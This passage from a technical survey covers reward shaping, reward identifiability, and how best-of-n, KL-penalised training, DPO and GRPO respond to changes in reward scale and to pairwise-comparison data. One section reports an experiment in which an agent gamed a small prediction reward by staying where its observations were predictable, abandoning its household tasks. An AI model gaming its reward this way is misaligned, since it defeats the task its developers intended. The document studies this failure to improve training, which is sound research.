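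Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces the rule to the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which remains after the cancellation. Actions affect where the task ends, so this term can affect which policy the agent chooses. In Grześ's example, two actions lead to terminal states with rewards of 0 and 100. If these states have potentials of 1000 and 10 respectively, and the starting state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards at γ = 0.9 are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the state with a reward of 0. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step only, but this does not work because the same difference in potential can arise between the states just before the end.

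The rule also applies when a training run stops after a fixed number of steps. The state where a run stops must have zero potential for that run, but it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

When a language model gives a single response to a prompt, every response ends the task. Shaping then subtracts the same amount, Φ(x), from the scores of all responses to prompt x, which leaves the best response unchanged, as before. But the general level of the scores matters when an agent takes many steps and can decide when to stop. If a reward model scores every step too high by the same amount, the agent gets extra reward for each additional step. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal this error, because it adds the same total to both clips.

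### Redistributing reward over successors

An agent chooses its action, but chance may determine which state follows. The reward can depend on that state, for example when a successful rewrite earns more than a failed one. To choose an action, the agent needs only the average of its reward over the possible successors, along with the value of what comes later. Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the successor state, for any change from R₁ to R₂ such that

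average of R₂(s, a, s′) over s′ = average of R₁(s, a, s′) over s′

for every state s and action a.

Suppose the programmer's rewrite is equally likely to succeed or fail. The true reward is 4 for success and 0 for failure, while a patch would get a reward of 1 for certain. A learned reward swaps the rewrite's two values, giving 0 for success and 4 for failure. The rewrite still averages 2, so it remains better than the patch, and every policy has the same expected return under both reward functions.

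Now better tools raise the chance of success to 90 per cent.

| | Success 50% likely | Success 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, true reward (4, 0) | 2 | 3.6 |
| Rewrite, learned reward (0, 4) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Patch, both rewards | 1 | 1 |

Choosing by the learned reward now leads to the patch, with a regret of 2.6. The programmer's preferences have not changed, and the learned reward was adequate in the environment where it was learned.

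Whether a learner can make this mistake depends on its data. If the data only show which action the programmer chooses at even odds, the learner cannot tell the two reward functions apart, however much data it has. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains for demonstrations by perfect decision makers and by two standard kinds of imperfect ones, whose choice probabilities depend on the values of the actions. If the learner can also get a comparison between a successful rewrite and a failed one, that one comparison is enough to reveal the mistake.

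### Moving a reward to a new environment

The rewrite example is a mild case of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For any true reward function, another reward function can give every action in every state the same average reward in the training environment, yet give very different average rewards in a new environment. For each action in each state where the probabilities of the next states differ between the two environments, the new average reward can be any number, chosen independently of the others.

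For the rewrite, let x be the reward for success and y the reward for failure. If L is the number picked, the two rewards must satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 2 in training, and 0.9x + 0.1y = L in the new environment.

Such a pair of equations always has a solution, because two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other. For L = −10, the solution is x = −13 and y = 17. The proof for any number of successors uses the same fact.

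Even a small difference between the environments is enough. If the chance of success rises from 50 to only 51 per cent, x = −598 and y = 602 still give an average of −10. But if a learning method restricts all rewards to between −10 and 10, this change in probability can move the average by at most 0.16. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the data alone, but a method that favours moderate rewards may still do well in a similar environment.

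*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the result in two ways. However similar the new environment is to the training environment, some pairs of reward functions that fit the training data rank policies in opposite, or nearly opposite, orders in the new one. This also happens if only the discount factor changes, as long as the agent's actions make a difference in some state. Potential shaping causes the disagreement when the discount factor changes, because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor they were made for.

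For instance, suppose an agent can stop immediately with a reward of 1, or wait one step with no reward and then stop with 1.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, so the agent should wait. Shaping with a potential of 10 in the waiting state and 0 elsewhere changes the two rewards for waiting to 9 and −8.5. Their discounted sum is still 9 − 0.9 × 8.5 = 1.35. At a discount factor of 0.5, the original rewards make waiting worth 0.75, so the agent should stop immediately. The same shaped rewards make waiting worth 9 − 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.75, so the agent waits.

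Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action prevents redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues show, but the assumption may be false. A learner that gives the rewrite a fixed reward of 2 will still use that value when the true average has risen to 3.6. It is better to use data from several environments. If the rewrite's average reward is known to be 2 at even odds and 3.6 at 90 per cent, the only solution is x = 4 and y = 0.

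### What each standard allows

How much a reward function may change depends on what has to stay the same. For a given environment and discount factor, the loosest standard is that the best policies remain the best. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the case exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] over s′ ≤ Ψ(s),

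with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁. They call such a change optimality-preserving. One can choose Ψ freely, and it becomes the best return available from each state under the new reward. The best actions must reach that return and all others must fall short of it, by however much.

This standard puts almost no constraint on the rewards of inferior actions. Suppose the programmer can choose between a very fast program, a patched one and a broken one, each with a certain outcome, and the rewards are 10, 6 and 0. Changing these to 1, 0 and 0.9 preserves the best choice but ranks the broken program above the patched one. That does no harm if the agent always finds and follows the best policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that training often falls short of the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies. The same applies to a language model trained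 with a KL penalty, because it still gives some probability to inferior responses.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other. In tasks that end, the potentials must again be zero in terminal states. Skalse and Abate also use this theorem to construct distances between reward functions.

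The strictest standard, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, requires a reward change to preserve a judge's preferences between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour, including lotteries that no policy could produce. The judge uses the return G as the utility, so these preferences stay the same exactly when G changes to c·G + m, with c positive. Skalse and colleagues show that multiplying every single-step reward by c multiplies the return by c, and that shaping with the same potential k in every starting state subtracts k from the return.

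They also prove that no other change has this effect, apart from changes to steps that the agent can never reach. The argument for the added constant runs as follows:

1. Suppose G′ = G − k for every course of behaviour from a starting state. Take any state s that the agent can reach, and fix one way of reaching it in n steps.
2. Every continuation from s then has the same beginning. The difference between G and G′ on the whole course is k, and their difference on the beginning is also fixed.
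3. The difference on the continuation must therefore be a fixed number, whatever the agent does after s. Call this number Φ(s).
4. The reward for a step from s to s′ is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′. Replacing G by G′ changes the return from s by −Φ(s) and the return from s′ by −Φ(s′), so the reward changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
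|---|---|
| Preferences between all lotteries over courses of behaviour | Positive scaling; shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; any change to unreachable steps |
| Ranking of all policies | Positive scaling; any potential shaping; successor redistribution |
| Set of best policies | Any optimality-preserving change |

Some reward changes can alter a judge's preferences without changing the ranking of policies, because a judge can compare outcomes that an agent can't choose between. For example, a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt may change which of two answers to different prompts a judge prefers, but it doesn't affect the ranking of policies because the agent doesn't choose its prompt. Similarly, a judge can compare a successful rewrite with a failed one, but the agent can only choose whether to attempt the rewrite.

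### When a sum of rewards can express a preference

All these results assume that some reward function represents the true preferences. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives what this requires. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to lotteries over courses of behaviour, and adds a condition called memorylessness, under which the better of two futures from a given state must not depend on how the agent got there.

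Memorylessness does not quite lead to a sum of rewards. If a step t comes before every possible future, it leaves all preferences between those futures the same. By the uniqueness theorem, the utility of "t and then the future" must be a positive affine transformation of the utility of the future alone:

u(t, then future) = r(t) + m(t) · u(future), with m(t) positive.

Each step has a reward r and a multiplier m on the return from all later steps. The usual discounted return is the special case where m is the same discount factor at every step.

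Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity, to get a plain sum, in which m is always 1. Under additivity, replacing the past within one branch of a lottery does not change that branch's weight relative to the others. The environment can still introduce discounting, because a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance that the task ends after each step.

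A preference can be memoryless without being additive. Suppose the programmer can publish the program or keep it private, and can improve it afterwards. If publishing doubles the value of later work, an improvement worth 3 to a private program is worth 6 to a public one. The programmer prefers improving the program to leaving it alone in either case, so the preference is memoryless. But the improvement needs a different reward in each case, so the rewards can be right only if the state records whether the program is public.

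If preferences depend only on the states where behaviour starts and ends, the utility is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, in contrast to gymnastics, where the whole performance counts. In a task like chess, the potential of the final state is the entire goal, so shaping with a potential that is nonzero at the end would add a second goal to the true one.

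Some preferences are not memoryless. For example, a user may want an answer to match the style of earlier answers, so which of two replies is better depends on the past. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express this. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest including more of the past in the state, as happens when a language model's prompt contains the whole conversation.

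## What does each training method need from the reward?

Potential shaping does not change the best response to a prompt. Other changes to the reward may alter a language model's behaviour, depending on how the developer turns scores into a policy. Some methods need only the order of the scores, while others need the size of every gap between them.

### Choosing the best of n samples

The simplest method does not train the language model further. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that this works well but takes too much computation for everyday use, because every query requires n responses. On a dialogue task, the benefit levelled off at 128 responses.

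Only the order of the scores within a prompt affects the choice. Scoring by the programmer's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 or by their squares selects the same program from any set of samples, and the scores for another prompt could follow a different scale. The ratios of the gaps between utilities still matter when a response's result is uncertain, as with code that may or may not run, because the score must then rank responses by expected utility.

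The method also needs more than the correct order of responses to each prompt if the developer pools responses to many prompts and trains on the highest-scoring ones. A prompt whose scores are all too high would then supply too many of the training examples.

### Training with a KL penalty

KL-penalised training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. For a single prompt, the best policy follows in four steps.

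1. Let π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.
3. The penalty for a policy π is the average, under π, of β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. Subtracting it from the average of the expression in step 2 cancels π₀ and leaves β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
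4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

For every prompt x, the best policy is thus

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The probability ratio of two responses is their ratio under the starting model, multiplied by exp([r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]/β). A prompt-dependent shift in the reward cancels in this difference, but a prompt-dependent scale multiplies it. For example, with two responses that are equally likely under the starting model and β = 1, tripling a reward gap of 1 raises the better response's probability from 73 to 95 per cent.

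Tripling all rewards has the same effect as cutting β to a third, so a developer can adjust β to correct a scale that is wrong by the same factor on every prompt. But no single β can correct a scale that is too large on some prompts and too small on others. With such a scale, the policy moves too far from the starting model on some prompts and not far enough on others.

At a fixed β, the only change to the reward that leaves the trained policy the same is a shift by a constant for each prompt. This follows from step 2, where the policy and the starting model together determine the reward up to the per-prompt constant β log Z. KL-penalised training therefore needs more information from the reward than choosing between lotteries does. Ratios of utility differences determine every choice between lotteries, but the trained policy also depends on the size of those differences relative to β.

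### Direct preference optimisation

Step 2 also makes it possible to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method that Rafailov and colleagues named direct preference optimisation (DPO). It expresses the reward through the policy, as β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

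P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)]).

DPO uses this formula to fit the language model to the judges' choices, as RLHF fits a reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt. Such a shift affects neither the comparisons nor the KL-penalised policy. Under mild assumptions, each equivalence class contains exactly one reward function of the form β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the one for which Z(x) = 1. DPO can therefore leave out the shift without excluding any policy that ordinary RLHF could reach.

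For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β = 1, then the best policy gives them probabilities of 73.1 and 26.9 per cent. The rewards in DPO's form are therefore log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62. The gap is still 1, but both rewards have fallen by 1.62. This shift can differ between prompts, so these rewards cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts.

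A shift in the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, without the β log Z(x) term, updates in ordinary reinforcement learning can be very noisy. In an experiment that used a film-review classifier as the true reward, DPO achieved a higher reward at every level of KL divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even though the two methods have the same optimum.

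### Group relative policy optimisation

Another way to remove the shift is to compare each response with others to the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each response gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

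Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the prompt's scale.

The advantages preserve the ratios of the gaps between rewards within a group. If a group contains one very fast, one patched and one broken program, with rewards of 10, 6 and 0, the advantages are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30. Rewards of 1000, 600 and 0 would give the same advantages. Squaring the original rewards to 100, 36 and 0 changes the advantages to 1.32, −0.23 and −1.10, so training would make the patched program less likely instead of more likely.

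With only two samples, even the ratios disappear. The mean is halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap is 10 or 0.1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that a group of two conveys only which response has the higher reward.

They also work out where training settles when GRPO includes a penalty for leaving the starting model. If a prompt has two possible answers with fixed rewards, the better answer ends with a probability of

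½ · [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4β · π₀)],

where π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The size of the reward gap does not appear in this formula. The table applies it to two equally likely answers at β = 1.

| Reward gap | Better answer, KL-penalised training | Better answer, GRPO with groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 71% |

With very large groups, every entry in the last column would be 85 per cent, because with two answers the standard deviation is proportional to the gap.

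GRPO's division and its penalty cause the difference from KL-penalised training. Where training settles, the penalty acts like the reverse KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), instead of KL(π ‖ π₀). Vojnovic and Yun show that removing the division and correcting the penalty together restore the usual RLHF objective, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G on the rewards.

The methods therefore tolerate different changes to the scores for one prompt. The constants, factors and other transformations in this table may differ between prompts.

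| Method | Changes that leave the result the same | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n | Any that preserve the order | Order |
| KL-penalised training at a fixed β | Adding a constant | Every gap, relative to β |
| DPO at a fixed β | Adding a constant to the reward behind the judges' choices | Every gap, relative to β |
| GRPO without the division, with a fixed penalty | Adding a constant | Every gap, relative to the penalty |
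| GRPO, groups of three or more | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive factor | Ratios of gaps |
| GRPO, groups of two, fixed rewards | Any that preserve the order | Order |

### When the division changes a decision

Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose each response has a fixed reward, there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy can learn each prompt without affecting the others. The best response to each prompt then has the highest advantage in any group where the rewards differ. With enough training, that response ends up with all the probability, so the division affects only the speed of learning.

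If rewards are random, the division can change which response training favours. Suppose a coding model can either patch the program, for a reward of 6, or attempt a rewrite, for a reward of 10 with a probability of 55 per cent and 0 otherwise. The patch has the higher average reward, 6 against 5.5. But in a group of one patch and one rewrite, the rewrite wins 55 per cent of the time, and each win counts as much as each loss. GRPO therefore trains the model to attempt the rewrite. In Vojnovic and Yun's terms, the objective becomes the probability of winning a comparison.

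Dividing by the standard deviation also matters when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Vojnovic and Yun show that, with large groups, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight β by it. The penalty is therefore weaker on prompts where the scores differ less, so a small score difference over wording can move the policy as far as a large one over dangerous advice.

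Even without a penalty, an update that improves one answer may worsen another, because a language model uses the same network for every prompt. The sizes of the advantages therefore act as weights. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, examine these weights when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem with probability p, training without the division maximises the average of p. With the division and large groups, it maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), a result they credit to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small rise in p then has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time.

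Suppose a network can raise its success rate either from 50 to 60 per cent on an algebra problem or from 5 to 12 per cent on a geometry problem. Without the division, the gains are 0.10 for algebra and 0.07 for geometry, so the algebra problem offers more. With the division, they are 0.20 and 0.26, so the geometry problem does. If both problems are equally important and the network gets one attempt at each, the division leads to the wrong choice.

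Bay and Yearick estimate the size of this effect from the success rates of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent would account for 13.9 per cent of the total training signal without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with the common group size of 8, the share rose less, from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because many groups of answers to such problems are all correct or all wrong and so provide no signal.

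In the same simulation of 6,000 problems, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99 per cent with the division and 88 per cent without it. The division therefore sped up learning on hard problems in this simulation. However, each problem had its own parameter, so none could improve by making another worse, and the simulation did not test what happens when hard problems compete with easier ones.

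### Experiments without the division

Tests on real language models give mixed results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6 per cent accuracy. A variant that removed the division and also changed the adjustment for answer length reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs. The average improvement was smaller than the difference between those two runs.

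The division seems to do more harm in long tasks where success is rare. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In a final test on 140 tasks, the model trained without the division succeeded in 57.9 per cent, compared with an average of 44.1 per cent for three standard runs.

Removing the division can also make training fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with separate rewards for making the right call and for writing it in the right format. Compared with standard GRPO, removing the division reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76 per cent to zero, although accuracy on the calls fell only from 30.2 to 29.3 per cent.

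These experiments measure success on tasks with fixed reward scales. They do not test whether a prompt with a large reward gap gets more weight than one with a small gap, which matters when training one policy requires trading off serious errors against trivial ones.

### Reweighting prompts on purpose

Developers sometimes want a prompt-dependent scale. If a model can make k attempts at a problem and a checker can recognise a correct one, the useful quantity is pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its slope with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is close to zero on problems that the model already solves reliably.

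*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty. Ordinary training produces the same policy if the developer multiplies the reward for a correct answer by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the best policy's success rate on that problem. For k = 4, the factor is 2.9 if p* is 10 per cent and 0.004 if it is 90 per cent. Dividing β by this factor on each problem instead gives the same policy, as the formula for π* implies. The developer can calculate p* before training from the starting model's success rate.

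Matrenok and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a harder competition. Training for a single attempt usually gave larger gains when the test allowed few attempts, but training with k above 1 gave larger gains as the number of attempts grew. The right weighting therefore depends on how people will use the model.

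Standard GRPO would cancel this multiplier, because its division removes any factor common to all responses to a prompt. For coding tasks with partial credit, Matrenok and colleagues use a nonlinear transformation. They first replace each score with the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher, which preserves only the order. They then apply a curve that depends on k and β. The curve changes the ratios of gaps within a prompt, and GRPO's division does not undo that change.

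### Shaping rewards under GRPO

Making a progress reward small does not make it safe under GRPO. Suppose success at a task earns 10 and four attempts all fail, with progress rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In a group with one success, three failures and no progress rewards, the success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Tiny differences between failures therefore have nearly as much influence as the difference between success and failure. Making the progress rewards ten times smaller would not change the advantages in the first group.

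Wang found that this effect can ruin training. In these experiments the agent predicted its next observation, and at each step it earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These changes add up to the overall change in accuracy during an attempt, so the total reward for prediction could never exceed 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task. Yet on the two main benchmarks, all eleven runs that kept both this reward and the usual division collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter household agent ended with a success rate of 1.0 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent without the prediction reward. It had learned to stay where its observations were perfectly predictable.

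The collapse depended on the division. Reducing the factor from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent it, but removing only the division raised the success rate to 51.6 per cent. Removing the prediction reward as well gave 52.6 per cent, so the prediction reward had no measurable benefit even when it did no harm. Leaving out groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly, raising the success rate to 39.6 per cent.

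The result is consistent with the theorem on potential shaping, because the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, and Wang's depended on the agent's own predictions. Wang's software also normalised the rewards of individual steps together, so it never used the totals in which the changes cancel. When GRPO normalises whole returns and all attempts start in the same state, subtracting the mean removes the constant that true shaping adds. But if the potential is not zero at the end, the returns of failed attempts can differ, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify those differences.

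### Adding several rewards

Developers often train separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add the scores. The sum depends on the relative scales of the models. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and response B scores 1 and 2. The sums are 4 and 3, so A ranks higher. If the harmlessness scale were three times as large, the sums would be 6 and 7, and B would rank higher. Each model would rank the responses the same way on either scale, but the sum is correct only if the scales give harmlessness the right weight relative to helpfulness. Adding a constant to one model's scores for all responses to a prompt still doesn't change their ranking.

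Under GRPO, a reward that varies a lot between responses can dominate the sum of rewards, whatever weights the developer intended, as *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, explains. *GDPO* addresses this by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. In its tool-use experiment, this raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76 to 81 per cent and average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent.

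Separate normalisation also changes how much of one reward offsets another from one prompt to the next. Suppose a group has two responses, one 10 points more helpful and the other 0.1 points more harmless. Normalisation turns each pair of scores into +1 and −1, so with equal weights the two responses tie. On another prompt, a 10-point lead in helpfulness might cancel a 5-point lead in harmlessness. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that responses with equal weighted sums need not get equal advantages under this method. It presents this as a benefit because training then retains more information about each reward. But if the weighted sum was the true objective, the method optimises a different one.

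Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, train a medical assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba. They normalise the rewards for correctness, safety and format against fixed reference statistics, so the scales do not depend on which responses are in a group. During training, they shift weight towards current weaknesses and safety risks. The exchange rates between the rewards therefore still change, but by a rule the developers chose.

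Multiplying rewards instead of adding them avoids having to choose their relative weights. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each response's quality score by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the response differs from the rest of its group. They chose multiplication because one reward could dominate a sum just by having a larger scale. They also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they say amplifies noise in finely graded rewards.

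Rescaling one factor multiplies all the products by the same amount, but adding a constant to it can now change their order. If one response has a quality of 2 and a diversity of 0.5, and another has a quality of 1 and a diversity of 0.9, the products are 1.0 and 0.9. Adding 10 to both quality scores makes the products 6.0 and 9.9, which reverses the order. The zero point has a clear meaning for mathematics problems, where a wrong answer gets exactly 0, but comparisons between responses don't determine one.

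Transforming scores nonlinearly before adding them also changes the objective, and some developers intend it to. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, argue that a plain sum lets high helpfulness make up for serious harm. They leave the helpfulness score unchanged and transform the harmlessness score h, doubling it if it is below 0 and replacing it with log(1 + h) if it is above. A response with a helpfulness of 5 and a harmlessness of −2 has a plain sum of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 of a response with a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of 1.5. After the transformation, the totals are 1 and 1.92, so the safer response scores higher.

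They tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with a larger model as the judge. Excluding ties, the judge found the new model's answers more harmless than the baseline's in 75 per cent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 per cent. When negative scores were not doubled, the new model won only 7 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons because it often avoided answering. With the doubling but without the logarithm, it won 65 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 60 per cent on helpfulness. The curve sets the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and the judge's preferences alone do not establish which trade-off is right for users.

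The threshold also makes the level of the harmlessness scores matter, which it doesn't in a plain sum. Adding 3 to both harmlessness scores in the example would leave every comparison between the responses the same, but the transformed totals would become 5.69 and 2.70, and the more harmful response would again have the higher total.

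## What can pairwise comparisons reveal?

Most of these training methods depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which a learner has to infer from how often judges choose differently. Even if judges choose by the true reward, apart from random error, their choices don't determine all of these sizes.

### From choice rates to gaps

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r(y) − r(y′) = (1/λ) · log[q/(1 − q)],

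where q is the rate at which judges pick y over y′. Statisticians call log[q/(1 − q)] the log-odds. At λ = 1, a rate of 50 per cent means that the two rewards are equal, and rates of 73, 88 and 99 per cent mean gaps of about 1, 2 and 4.6.

Suppose the programmer compares finished programs many times, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 and a precision of 0.3.

| Comparison | True gap | Choice rate | Log-odds |
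|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast over patched | 4 | 77% | 1.2 |
| Patched over broken | 6 | 86% | 1.8 |
| Very fast over broken | 10 | 95% | 3.0 |

A learner who doesn't know the precision can still divide 1.8 by 3.0 to get 0.6, the programmer's indifference probability, without asking the programmer about a lottery.

The calculation assumes that the programmer's errors depend on utility and not on strength of preference, which can have different ratios.

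### Why perfect choices reveal less

If the programmer never made a mistake, all three rates would be 100 per cent. Squaring the utilities to get 100, 36 and 0 would then produce the same data, but it would reverse the choice between the patch and an even gamble on the rewrite. If the programmer sometimes makes mistakes, the two sets of utilities predict different error rates. The programmer confuses "very fast" with "patched" more often than "patched" with "broken" under the original utilities, and less often under the squared ones.

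Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in general, comparisons with logistic noise carry cardinal information, while noiseless ones carry only ordinal information. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove a similar result for demonstrations: noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. In their simulations of small random environments, a learner inferred the reward better from a moderately noisy demonstrator than from a perfect one. The learner was given the exact noise model, which is rarely available for human judges.

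Too much noise is also unhelpful. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) calculates the Fisher information in one label, which measures how precisely the label can determine a quantity. If the judge's precision λ is known, the information about the reward gap is λ²q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the judge picks the better response. This is zero for a judge who chooses at random and approaches zero for one who is almost never wrong. For any given gap, it is highest when q is about 92 per cent.

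### Comparing whole courses of behaviour

When behaviour takes many steps, what pairwise comparisons can reveal also depends on what the judge compares. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward remain undetectable even with unlimited data. When the comparisons are noisy, they assume the noise is logistic with a known precision.

| What the judge compares | Noise | Changes that the data cannot detect |
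|---|---|---|
| Fragments of behaviour, of any length | Logistic | Changes to impossible steps |
| Whole courses of behaviour | Logistic | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; changes to unreachable steps |
| Lotteries over whole courses | None | The same as in the row above, and positive scaling |
| Whole courses of behaviour | None | At least the same as for lotteries |
| Fragments of behaviour, of any length | None | At least positive scaling and changes to impossible steps |

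Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the most about the reward because they include comparisons between a single step and no step. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so how often the step is chosen determines its reward. These comparisons can also detect potential shaping, which cancels over a whole trajectory but changes the returns of fragments. Real data sets, such as Christiano and colleagues' pairs of video clips, rarely include comparisons with an empty fragment.

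Noiseless comparisons of fragments sometimes contain cardinal information too. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, if a judge prefers two steps with a reward of a each to one step with a reward of b, then b is less than 1.9a. Such comparisons determine the whole reward function up to a positive scale in some environments, but in others they may determine little more than the ranking and signs of the step rewards.

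A language model's single response does not involve such sums, so noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the responses. Comparisons are also usually between responses to the same prompt, so even noisy ones determine the rewards at best up to an unknown constant for each prompt. The theorem on whole courses avoids this problem because its judge also compares courses that begin in different states.

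Choices between lotteries reveal the ratios of gaps without any noise, because known probabilities take its place.

### Noise as the unit of measurement

The Bradley-Terry formula contains the precision λ and the reward gap only as a product, so doubling the gap and halving λ leaves every choice rate the same. Developers usually set λ to 1, which measures rewards in units of choice noise. This is harmless if judges are equally precise on every prompt, because adjusting β corrects the scale.

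But precision may differ between prompts. Suppose judges compare two answers about spelling and two about the dose of a medicine. The difference between the medical answers matters ten times as much but is ten times as hard to see. The starting model gives each pair of answers equal probabilities, and β = 1.

| | Spelling | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 10 |
| Judges' precision | 1 | 0.1 |
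| Rate of choosing the better answer | 73% | 73% |
| Learned gap, assuming λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer after training on the true reward | 73% | above 99.99% |
| Better answer after training on the learned reward | 73% | 73% |

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same positive factor leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The factor can be different for every prompt. Ratios of reward gaps on one prompt are still correct, but gaps on different prompts are not in a common unit, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this.

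In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for models that give each response its own amount of noise. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the ambiguity only because it fixes the noise in advance. Some methods add other information, such as whether each response exceeds a fixed standard of quality.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". If judges split evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that few people notice. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses a reward gap of zero.

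Low precision also increases the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. By Xing's bound, keeping the chance of a wrong answer to 5 per cent takes at least 4 labels if the gap times the precision is 1, and at least 325 if it is 0.1.

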